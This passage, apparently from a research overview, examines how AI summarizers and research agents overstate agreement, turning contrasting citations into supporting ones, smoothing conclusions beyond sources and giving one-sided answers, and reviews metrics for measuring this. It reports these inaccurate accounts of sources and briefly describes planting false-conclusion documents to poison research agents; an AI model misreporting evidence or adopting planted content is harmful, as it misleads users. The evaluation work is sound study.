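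The human summaries are the best evidence against the objection. The medical experts at *Journal Watch* summarized the same articles without a significant increase in generalized conclusions, so shortening a medical paper doesn't require broader claims. But they write for medical readers and probably follow the same conventions as the journals, whereas the models weren't told who would read their summaries. Summaries by newspaper journalists or university press officers would make a better comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that those writers may exaggerate more often than the *Journal Watch* experts.

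Generics are another check, because a writer can switch to the present tense and still keep a claim's limits. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 of its 200 summaries and removed them in 17. If the model were only paraphrasing loosely, the two numbers should be closer, as they were for Claude 2 (13 and 12).

Genre probably explains much of the 26–73% range, but it doesn't explain the dulaglutide summary, which drops the trial's conditions and adds the word "safe". The published percentages don't show how many of the changes were like that one and how many were like the change from "was" to "is".

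### A source cited in disagreement becomes one cited in support

Scientific papers often cite earlier work to disagree with it. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do the same. One of its examples is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking.

- **Before:** The human authors cite research showing that language models "fail to achieve functional ToM".
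- **After:** GPT-5.1 cites a different paper to show that language models "can exhibit emergent Theory of Mind-like capabilities".

Liu and colleagues took 1,746 papers from computational linguistics conferences held in 2025 and removed each sentence that contained a citation, almost 64,000 in all. For each gap, they gave six models, including GPT-5.1, the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side. The models had to choose real papers to cite and write a replacement sentence.

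An LLM judge labelled each human sentence and each model's replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. In the human sentences, 21% of citations were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentions. Only 11–17% of the models' citations were contrasting, and five of the six models produced more supporting citations than the humans did.

When the human citation was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting only 35–51% of the time, depending on the model. It was supporting 13–31% of the time and neutral otherwise. Supporting citations became contrasting in only 4–8% of cases. A second judge found that even fewer contrasting citations stayed contrasting, at 20–32%.

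These rates don't measure how often a model misreports a source it has read, because the models had to guess what belonged in the gap. A human expert with the same two surrounding sentences would also guess wrong some of the time, though Liu and colleagues didn't test how often. The category is also broader than disagreement, because claiming to improve on an earlier method is enough for a citation to count as contrasting.

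The overall shares are more informative than the sentence-by-sentence matches, because a writer who guessed badly but had no preference for agreement could still produce about as many contrasting citations as the original authors. The shift towards support doesn't seem to come from the judge. When three people labelled a small sample of 77 originals and GPT-5.1's replacements, the contrasting share by majority vote still fell from 26% to 18%, and the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

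If a model made the same switch while summarizing a debate, each error would change the margin by two, because one side would lose a source and the other would gain it. In the congestion-charge example, turning one of the three independent opponents into a supporter would change the count from four in favor and three against to five in favor and two against, with one mixed, making the false sentence "most commentators support the charge" look true.

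## How often research reports and debate answers overstate agreement

No published study appears to have measured how often AI summaries overstate agreement by comparing each use of "widely", "consensus" or "critics say" with the number of sources behind it. Biswas and Lin counted appeals to authority in real chatbot replies but did not check them against sources. The available rates come from studies of related faults, such as conclusions that go beyond their sources or answers that leave out one side of a debate. This evidence is indirect, and some of it is more relevant than the rest.

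A confident conclusion certainly doesn't guarantee that many sources support it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents arguing for a false conclusion among the sources available to research agents. Six open-source setups adopted the conclusion in 55% of reports on average after one planted document, and in 58% after five. (Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to the number, going from 27% with one document to 54% with three.)

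### Conclusions that go beyond the cited sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies smoothing, which it defines as stating a conclusion more decisively or broadly than the cited documents together support. Smoothing differs from outright invention because at least some of the evidence must support the conclusion.

One of their examples is close to overstated agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in a report that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, helps the model handle new kinds of problems, while training on worked examples tends to make it memorize. Some of the evidence cited in the report supports this, but other evidence cited there shows that training on worked examples can also carry over to new problems and sometimes does better than reinforcement learning. A reader would think the question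 was settled when it is still disputed.

Their method, SmoothScore, has four main steps:

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A language model picks out the main conclusions of a report, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and conditions.
2. **Collect evidence on both sides.** For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence. A second, skeptical agent searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts it.
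3. **Group the evidence by aspect.** A model sorts the evidence by the part of the conclusion it addresses, such as cost or performance, so that the judge compares findings about the same thing.
4. **Score the conclusion from 1 to 5.** GPT-5 decides how much the conclusion would have to change to represent the evidence faithfully. A 1 means no change and a 2 means adding a caveat. A 3 means changing something material, such as the scope or the level of confidence. A 4 means narrowing the conclusion substantially or presenting the evidence as mixed, and a 5 means replacing it.

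The judge does not score a claim by counting the items for and against it. For the claim that reinforcement learning would become "a mainstream component" of training, the agents found 61 items for and 77 against. The judge still gave it a 2, because a method can be mainstream without being the best choice everywhere.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks, mostly technical questions about AI and computer science. The table shows the range across the benchmarks. Luna and Sol are OpenAI models, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open-source research agents.

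| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even in the best result, Luna's on one benchmark, 22.6% of conclusions had a material problem. Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents. Among reports by the same system, citing more documents had almost no relationship with smoothing (a correlation of 0.03), so the number of documents cited probably doesn't explain Gemini's scores.

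Three patterns recurred across systems:

- **Unsupported composition:** joining separate findings into a result that nobody tested. One report claimed that three ways of making a model cheaper to run would together prevent slowdowns, though its sources had only tested them separately.
- **Scope expansion:** dropping the conditions under which a result holds, much as Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of single papers.
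- **Premature closure:** using language that sounds final. One report wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces.

Smoothing also seemed stronger in answers about which of two approaches was more promising, and in overviews of a topic. When comparing two approaches, the model has to choose a side and may then leave out the evidence against its choice. The researchers based this observation on reading examples and did not measure the difference.

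### What the smoothing score leaves out

Overstating how many people hold a view is only one way for a report to get a high score, which is a bad result. A report would also get a high score if it recommended a drug at every dose when its sources tested only one.

The method can also miss words that state how many people hold a view. The extraction step removes phrases such as "studies show" and "according to", so it might reduce "most experts expect the charge to cut traffic" to "the charge will cut traffic". If the traffic data supported that claim, it would score 1 even if nobody had surveyed the experts. The judge is also instructed not to treat the number of items on each side as evidence of consensus. That is sensible for assessing evidence, but it means the score can't show whether "most" was accurate.

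The human check supports the ranking of systems more than it supports the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system wrote them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time. However, that researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more.

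GPT-5 also put the systems further apart than the researcher did. It gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini Deep Research 3.04, while the researcher gave them 1.96 and 2.71. Two other LLM judges were harsher on every system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini Deep Research an average of 4.42. All of them put Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini Deep Research last. So it seems safe to say that Gemini Deep Research smoothed more than Luna, but the figures in the table could have been very different with another judge.

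The evidence the agents collect does seem useful. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports with it, their scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with only 0.4 and 1.1 points when they revised without it. The reports also became two to three times as long, which may have helped them cover more of the marking scheme.

### Reading the documents and asking for caution

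One likely cause of smoothing is that the agents read little of what they cite. On the largest benchmark, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which can include little about a study's limitations.

Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full, but that figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, and the researchers couldn't see how much of it the model received. Opening pages doesn't guarantee a low score either. QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages on the same benchmark, and 55% of its conclusions still scored 3 or more. However, QUEST saw only extracts that another model had selected to suit the goal of each visit.

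Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether access to the full text would help. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again, either with web search or with the full text of the documents their first reports had cited. They ran each version with and without instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources warranted it. The table shows the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more.

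| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination cut smoothing by more than the two separate effects added together. This makes sense, since an instruction to report disagreement can't do much if the model's input doesn't include any. The reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the improvement did not come from leaving content out.

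The result is encouraging but probably overstates the method's benefit a little. The instructions list roughly the same faults that the judge penalizes, so they may have led the models to write in a style it scores highly. The models also received only documents that their own earlier searches had selected, so the test could not correct for a skewed search.

### Answers that leave out one side

An easier check is whether an answer mentions the other side at all. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *DeepTRACE* with 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on controversial issues. The questions are leading, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

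A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for that view and one against it. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5 out of 5 for how confident it sounded. The confidence scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on 100 answers.

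| Mode (August 2025) | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% |

Almost all of Copilot's answers were one-sided even though none was overconfident, which shows that a cautious tone does not mean an answer covers both sides. In Perplexity's ordinary search mode, more than 83% of answers were one-sided and over 90% sounded very confident.

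The threshold is very lenient towards long answers. GPT-5 Deep Research averaged about 142 statements per answer, so an answer with 141 statements for a view and one against it would pass. This may partly explain why it had the lowest rate in the table. The leniency also makes the 54.7% more striking, since those answers contained no opposing statements.

However, the wording of the questions strongly encourages one-sided answers. A person asked why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels would probably list reasons too. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 Deep Research's answers agreed with the question both when it was framed in favor of one side of a debate and when it was framed against it. Two users with opposite assumptions could therefore each conclude that the evidence supported them. Neutral questions would probably produce fewer one-sided answers,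 and the systems are more than a year old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current products give such answers.

A one-sided answer also doesn't always misstate opinion. An answer that gave only the case for the congestion-charge proposal put to the Australian economists would represent that panel fairly well, because 96% of them agreed with it. Some one-sided answers don't describe opinion. For example, "Here are the main arguments against the charge" is accurate whether 5% or 95% of people accept those arguments.

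A two-sided answer can also be wrong. For example, "Most economists reject congestion charges, though some support them" includes both sides but gets the majority backwards. One-sidedness is better understood as a measure of omission, which can lead readers to overestimate agreement even when the answer makes no claim about it.

### Claims that some of the documents contradict

*ConflictScore* comes closest to counting sources. It breaks a response into small factual claims and compares each claim with each document separately, to determine whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. Many older checks pass a claim if any document supports it, even if other documents contradict it.

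The method produces two figures. The first is the share of claims with at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document. The second is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

The method counts partial support as support. In the example with 12 documents, seven support the claim "the charge is a bad idea", one mixed document partly supports it, and four contradict it, so the figure is 4/12, or 0.33. Counting the five reprints as one source would leave four sources on each side and raise the figure to 0.5, but the method treats all documents equally.

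The labelling is fairly reliable. On 2,293 test examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93% accurate at identifying whether the documents conflicted about a claim, and 92% accurate on the examples from contentious questions. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote the short reports on 100 contested questions mentioned earlier. In those reports, 50% to 56% of the claims had documents on both sides, depending on the model and prompt. The average contradicting share was 0.14 to 0.19.

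Together, the two figures show roughly how lopsided the conflicts were. Claims with no contradicting documents add nothing to the average, so nearly all of it must come from the conflicted half. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the basic prompt, 0.146/0.513 is about 0.28, so at most about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted a typical conflicted claim. The claims usually matched the side with more documents, although counting partial support as support exaggerates this. Many of them might have been accurate with the words "according to most of the documents" added, since the more common problem was that they didn't mention the minority.

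The most detailed instructions to be balanced made little difference, reducing GPT-5.4 Mini's share of conflicted claims from 51.3% to 50.2% and raising Qwen3-32B's from 53.9% to 55.8%. This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, where similar instructions and full documents more than halved smoothing. That experiment used different, mostly smaller models, but the scoring method probably matters too. *ConflictScore* judges claims one at a time, so the same improvement in wording could lower a smoothing score without changing the share of conflicted claims.

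In a separate test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling models about the conflicts and having them answer again improved accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. Even a correct count of documents can lead a model to the wrong answer. In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative pages contradicted it.

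### Health conclusions compared with expert reviews

All of these measures start from the question or the supplied documents. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compare answers with an outside standard, the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. The systems they tested had to find the evidence themselves, unlike in the earlier tests that supplied the trials behind such reviews.

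The main test used 268 reviews, all published after the main models' training data ended. Each system searched the web and wrote a one-paragraph conclusion. In one version, the researchers blocked the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them so that a system couldn't copy the answer. A language model then split each conclusion into individual facts and compared them with the review.

The overall score, F1, combines how many of the system's facts the review supports (with a penalty for contradictions) and how many of the review's conclusions the system covers. A perfect score is 1, and the reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when put through the same process. The best of the eight systems, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 with the reviews blocked. It scored 0.508 when it could access them, so much of its apparent skill came from finding the reviews themselves. In the September 2026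 round, which used 185 newer reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked.

Across systems and settings, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. These rates depend heavily on how many facts each conclusion contains. With the reviews unblocked, only 4.3% of GPT-5.1's facts contradicted the review, but it wrote about 54 facts per conclusion, so 84.0% of its conclusions contained a contradiction. With the reviews blocked, DR Tulu's rate of contradicted facts was slightly higher, at 5.3%, but only 44.8% of its conclusions contained a contradiction because it wrote about 16 facts per conclusion.

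Products that people already use for health questions had similar problems, even though they had access to the Cochrane reviews. At least one contradiction appeared in 56.3% of answers from Google's AI Overviews, 59.0% from Google's AI Mode and 50.8% from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians.

An outside standard catches errors that a comparison with cited documents can't. An agent that found three unrepresentative trials and summarized them faithfully would get a good smoothing score but do badly against the outside standard. But synthesis failures were more common than search failures. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of search or source selection in six. The synthesis failures included presenting "very uncertain" evidence as more certain than it was.

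That is the part of the study most relevant to overstated agreement, along with the overly broad conclusions found in a separate reading of 30 answers. Both samples are too small to give a rate. Some of the contradictions erred in the other direction, such as reporting a real benefit as no effect. A Cochrane review reports what the trials found and how certain the evidence is, not how many researchers accept it.

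### Why the rates can't be averaged

The main percentages from these studies count different things, so although they cover a similar range, they don't support a single estimate that AI systems overstate agreement about half the time.

| Study | What counts as a problem | Standard of comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singha Roy and colleagues | A main conclusion that needs a material change | Documents the report cites | 23–93% of conclusions |
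| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | An answer without statements on both sides | View implied by the question | 55–95% of answers |
| *ConflictScore* | A claim that some documents support and others contradict | Documents supplied to the model | 50–56% of claims |
| Jung and colleagues | A conclusion with at least one contradicted fact | Cochrane review | 45–84% of conclusions |

A rate can change greatly depending on whether it counts conclusions or whole reports. Luna's reports on the largest benchmark contained about seven conclusions each, and 29% of those conclusions scored 3 or more. If the conclusions scoring 3 or more were spread at random, about 90% of the reports would contain at least one.

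The choice of questions matters just as much. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used leading questions about controversies, while the reports in *ConflictScore* covered subjects on which the researchers already knew the documents disagreed. Singha Roy and colleagues selected questions that required combining many sources. None of these studies sampled the questions people ordinarily ask, so even a perfect average of their results would not give the error rate for ordinary use.

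A false breadth claim could pass one test and fail another. In the congestion-charge example, "Most commentators oppose the charge, though a few support it" is false because only three of eight independent sources oppose it. The sentence would pass the test on debate answers because it is not one-sided. SmoothScore might reduce it to "the charge is a bad idea" and give it a high score because the evidence is mixed. That score would indicate that the sentence is too decisive, but would not test whether "most" is accurate.

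Comparisons within a study are much safer, because the questions, the judge and the unit stay the same. Sonnet 5's improvement from 61% to 25% is good evidence that reading whole documents with instructions to be careful reduces smoothing. Comparing that 25% with GPT-5 Deep Research's 54.7% for one-sided answers would not show that AI systems had become more accurate about disagreement.

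## Measuring stated breadth against a count of sources

Checking whether "most" is accurate requires counting the sources that support each view. Summarizing programs had trouble with such words before chatbots. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) describes a product-review summarizer that had difficulty using phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers" accurately. During training, the few reviews supporting such a phrase were hard to find in a large collection, so the model learned to predict the phrase from the words it had already written.

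Researchers have developed several methods that count opinions, though none of them was designed to check a quantifier.

### Key point analysis

Key point analysis matches each comment to short statements, called key points, and reports how many comments match each one. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with about 7,000 arguments on 28 topics. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side without seeing the arguments, and annotators then matched the arguments to the points. At least 60% of the annotators had to agree on a match. By that rule, 72.5% of the arguments matched at least one key point and 4.7% matched none. The other 22.8% were ambiguous because the annotators disagreed.

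On whether to ban homeschooling, the most common point was that mainstream schools are essential for developing social skills, with 61 matching arguments. The most common point against a ban, that parents should be free to choose their children's education, had only 28. Yet the four points for a ban had 105 matches in total and the six points against it had 115. A summary that ranked single points would make the supporters of a ban look dominant. (Neither total is a headcount, because an argument can match two points. The contributors were also asked to write arguments for and against, so the totals say nothing about public opinion.)

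Later in 2020, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, automated the choice of key points by picking short, clear comments from the collection. When they applied it to a community survey in Austin, Texas, the top point, "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", matched 9% of comments, and "Austin needs better public transportation" matched 8%.

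One comment matched to the monorail point reads, in full, "Traffic flow is terrible!" The annotators accepted that match, so a complaint about traffic counted as support for a monorail. They accepted 74% of the monorail matches and 90% of the public transport matches. Multiplying each share by its accuracy gives 6.7% for the monorail and 7.2% for public transport, which reverses the order. This correction removes false matches but can't add the comments the program missed. It also leaves the misleading wording in place, so the paper suggests changing the point to "Reduce traffic congestion" and matching the comments again.

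In product reviews, the most common error was matching a comment to a point with the opposite meaning, such as matching praise to a complaint. Each such error changes the margin between the two sides by two comments.

The reference group also matters. When the program analysed 267 comments in favour of abolishing "three-strikes" sentencing laws, 30% matched the point that the laws unfairly punish people for minor offences. Reporting this as "30% of people" would be wrong, because the figure covers only comments for abolition.

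### The August 2026 critique

In August 2026, Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, argued that the standard data for this task can't support reliable shares. They examined the test set of ArgKP21, an extension of the 2020 data, and found three problems:

- **Mixed groups.** Annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point expressed its reasoning. For groups made by Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model, the figure was 86%.
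- **Duplicate points.** Only 53% of the key points expressed distinct ideas, compared with 95% of the model's.
- **Missed matches.** On the one topic they checked, annotators confirmed only about a third of the arguments labelled as matching nothing. The rest fitted an existing key point.

Each problem changes the shares. If 40% of comments make one argument and the analysis splits them evenly between two near-identical points, each point gets 20%, and a common view looks like two minor ones.

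Deciding what counts as a duplicate takes judgment, though. One list in favour of compulsory child vaccination had five points, which an annotator reduced to two. The annotator merged "Routine child vaccinations are necessary to protect others" into "Child vaccination saves lives". Another annotator could reasonably keep those points separate, since the first is about other people's children, and would then report different shares from the same arguments.

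Shi and Cocarascu built a replacement benchmark called ArgKP-X. It has 15 sets of 30 to 50 arguments, with five sets for each of three topics. A language model drafted groups of arguments, annotators removed wrong matches and reassigned leftover arguments, and one of the researchers reviewed what remained. Annotators who compared the new groups with the old ones preferred the new ones in all 15 cases.

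The annotators rated the grouping, the wording of the points and the coverage. Only two LLM judges rated the shares, so the evidence that the shares improved is weaker than the evidence that the groups did. The benchmark shows how much shares depend on the sample. Two sets of arguments about regulating social media produced partly different key points. One emphasized platform accountability, and the other emphasized crime prevention and data protection.

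### How many reviews support a summary

Key point analysis produces its own list of opinions. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, instead scores a summary that already exists. For each sentence, a program counts the reviews that imply it:

opinion prevalence = the average, over the summary's sentences, of (reviews that imply the sentence / all reviews)

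A sentence scores 0 if an earlier sentence already implies it, since otherwise a summary could score well by repeating the most popular opinion. A sentence such as "It is a shoe" also scores 0, because it follows merely from having bought the product.

Malon tested this on 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each. The three sets of human-written summaries scored between 0.218 and 0.238. Sentences picked at random from the reviews did almost as well, at 0.179 to 0.193. A simple program that kept adding the most widely supported sentence scored 0.474, so the human summaries averaged less than half of the possible prevalence.

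Malon's explanation is that people can't remember, compare and count so many opinions. That is convincing for hundreds of reviews but less so for eight. Human writers may also put several details in one sentence, and few reviews support every detail. Splitting the reviews into simpler sentences beforehand raised two summarizing systems to about the human level, which fits this explanation.

A low score is not necessarily a fault, either. Bland sentences that everyone agrees with score high, and reporting a minority view lowers a summary's score. In the congestion-charge example, the summary "The charge is a bad idea" would score 7/12, or 0.58, if each document counted as a review. Adding "The charge is a good idea", which four documents support, would lower the average to 0.46, although the longer summary describes the debate better.

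The metric can't verify a quantifier such as "most", because the program checks whether a single review implies each sentence, and no single review can imply "most buyers found the shoes narrow". The program is also only moderately accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) of 80%.

### Coverage, validity and shares

Other researchers measure whether an answer includes the full range of views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two formulas, which compare the views in an answer with a reference set of views that people actually hold:

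coverage = views in both the answer and the reference set / views in the reference set

validity = views in both the answer and the reference set / views in the answer

An answer that gives three of four real views and one invented view scores 0.75 both on the share of real views it includes and on validity, the share of its listed views that are real. Without the validity score, a model could raise its score by listing as many positions as possible.

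In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well answers from eight models covered the viewpoints of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that people consider reasonable in public debate. Participants wrote their own opinions, voted on each other's statements and rated how well the answers represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

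The models covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on average, counting a viewpoint as covered only if its supporters found its treatment adequate. This standard is stricter than checking whether an answer mentions the view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead breaks people's written responses into separate claims and checks how many of them an answer covers. It found that coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs.

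Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated coverage with each viewpoint weighted by the number of people who hold it. They found six viewpoints on gun control, and they describe an imaginary answer that covers two of them: the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%). Its unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.66.

Even the weighted version doesn't measure whether an answer describes the shares accurately. An answer stating that most people hold the mixed position and only a few want stricter laws would still get 0.66 if both groups felt represented.

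An answer can cover every view and still misreport how many people hold them. Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example in which 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want more with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. A summary that reports these shares as 10%, 30% and 60% has perfect coverage and validity, but it presents the least popular view as the majority's.

Total variation distance detects this error. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and true shares, here (40 + 0 + 40)/2 = 40 percentage points. 40% of residents would have to change their answer to make the summary true.

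A summary can also omit a view and still have a small distance. If the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, a summary that reports 70%, 30% and 0% is off by only 10 points, yet it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds. Coverage would detect the omission, so the two measures work best together. But calculating the distance requires a number for every view, and most summaries describe the shares in words.

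### A direct test of breadth claims

No published benchmark appears to combine these parts into a check of words such as "most". The test below is a construction from them, not an established method:

1. **Extract each breadth claim** with its quantifier, its noun and the view it describes. In "most commentators oppose the charge", these are "most", "commentators" and opposition to the charge.
2. **Fix the reference group.** The noun usually narrows it down. If "commentators" could mean either those in the documents read or all commentators on the charge, test both meanings.
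3. **Count the independent sources** in that group, so that reprints of one statement count once, and calculate the share that holds the view.
4. **Compare the share with the range for the word**, using either its literal meaning or the range that readers give it.
5. **Record a signed error.** If the share is below the range, the error is the bottom of the range minus the share, which is positive. If the share is above the range, the error is the top of the range minus the share, which is negative. Inside the range it is zero.

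A positive error means the summary overstated how many people hold the view. Unlike SmoothScore's scale from 1 to 5, the error has a direction and is measured in percentage points.

In the congestion-charge example, three of the eight independent sources (37.5%) oppose the charge. "Most" literally means more than 50%, so "most commentators oppose the charge" overstates opposition by more than 12.5 points. The table compares this with other sentences and ranges.

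| Sentence | Measured share | Range for the word | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most commentators oppose the charge" | 37.5% | Over 50% (literal) | At least +12.5 |
| "Most commentators oppose the charge" | 37.5% | 60–100% (readers) | +22.5 |
| "Most of the documents oppose the charge" | 58% | Over 50% (literal) | 0 |
| "Some economists on the panel supported the proposal" | 96% | 10–50% (readers) | −46 |

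The sign of the error applies to the view named in the sentence, which may be a minority view. If 40% of economists objected to a proposal and a summary said "few economists object", the error would be −10, because readers take "few" to mean 0–30%. The summary understates objection and therefore overstates agreement. It would be better for developers to report positive and negative errors separately, because the average could be near zero even for a model that was often badly wrong in both directions.

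With so few sources, a single labelling mistake has a large effect. If the mixed source actually opposes the charge, the share rises to 50%. "Most" would still be false, but the gap would shrink from 12.5 points to zero.

### What eight sources can show about wider opinion

If "commentators" means the eight in the documents read, the count is complete and the only uncertainty is in the labels. If it means everyone who has commented on the charge, the eight are a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true shares that a sample is compatible with:

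(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of sources and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.375 and n = 8, the interval runs from about 14% to 69%. Opponents could be a small minority of all commentators or more than two thirds of them, so we can't infer wider opinion from the sample. If the claim is about wider opinion, the test should record it as unsupported, since nobody knows whether it is false.

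A larger sample would narrow the interval. If 24 of 64 independent sources opposed the charge, the share would still be 37.5%, but the top of the interval would fall just below 50% and "most" could be rejected. Even then, the formula assumes a random sample of sources. Search engines don't pick sources at random, and the interval doesn't account for a search that favours one side.

### Where the true share comes from

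A careful count of the documents a model read gives the true share that support a view, but a claim about how many experts hold that view needs evidence from outside those documents.

**Expert surveys** are the most direct source, because respondents state their own views. The poll of Australian economists can be used to check a claim about that panel and, less reliably, one about economists in general. But surveys exist for few questions, and the claim in a summary rarely matches the survey question exactly.

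A survey can test a claim of "consensus" only after someone chooses a threshold for the word. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, notes that some definitions are about unity, which may be impossible to measure, while others are based on numbers of votes. Only the vote-based definitions provide a share to compare with the survey results.

**Literature counts** are available for far more questions, but they count papers rather than people. A physicist who writes 30 papers in favour of a theory counts 30 times, and one who rejects it without publishing on the subject doesn't count at all.

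Language models make it practical to count much larger literatures. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* started with 179,538 publications on superconductivity and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. GPT-5 mini scored each paper's support for nine proposed mechanisms from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), and 5,446 papers scored above zero for at least one mechanism.

These papers had 9,740 non-zero scores, or about 1.8 per paper, because one paper can partly support several mechanisms. The shares of papers that support each mechanism would therefore add up to about 179%, so a summary couldn't treat them like votes in an election. The scale also has no value for opposition, so it can't distinguish a paper that argues against a mechanism from one that never mentions it, or show how many physicists reject a theory.

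The count also depends on how the sources are weighted. In a second analysis, the researchers multiplied each score by the paper's citations and gave more weight to newer research techniques. A technique's weight halved about every 14 years after its introduction. This weighting shifted support in several families of materials. For elemental superconductors such as lead, support moved from the conventional explanation, which involves crystal vibrations, towards the alternatives.

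The paper suggests that this reveals emerging reinterpretations, but the weights could also have produced the shift, since the conventional theory is the textbook explanation for these materials. The method doesn't record whether a citation is supportive or critical, so a paper that many physicists cite to refute it would gain influence.

The researchers tested the stability of the scores on 50 papers, but stable scores don't show which version is closer to expert opinion. The researchers did not compare either version with a survey of physicists.

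### Why one good paper isn't enough

Another standard is a curated database, in which specialists add or remove entries as evidence accumulates. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, used five such databases to label 718 claims in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics as supported or refuted. For one database, they counted newly added claims about pairs of interacting molecules as supported if at least two publications backed them, and counted claims that curators had removed as refuted.

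On the 406 claims from two of the biology databases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference for each claim. Its verdicts agreed with the labels only 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. Always answering "supported" would have scored 54.7%, since that was the label for 222 of the claims. (The comparison is a little harsh, because the model could also answer "uncertain", which never matched a label.)

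In both conditions, the model answered "refuted" too often, apparently because it treated a lack of support in the abstracts as evidence against the claim. Most of the systems that searched repeatedly did better. One exception, OpenScholar, agreed with the labels on fewer than half of the claims, mainly because it often answered "uncertain". The researchers' own system, which keeps a structured record of the evidence it finds, agreed with the labels on 78% of the claims from one database and 80% of those from the other.

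An abstract can therefore be accurate and relevant without showing what a field has concluded. This matters for the direct test because a developer might check "most experts agree" against a single authoritative paper. The labels record what curators decided, not how many biologists agree, so they could help test the direction of a consensus claim but not whether it should say "most" or "nearly all".

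### A displayed count that disagreed with the text

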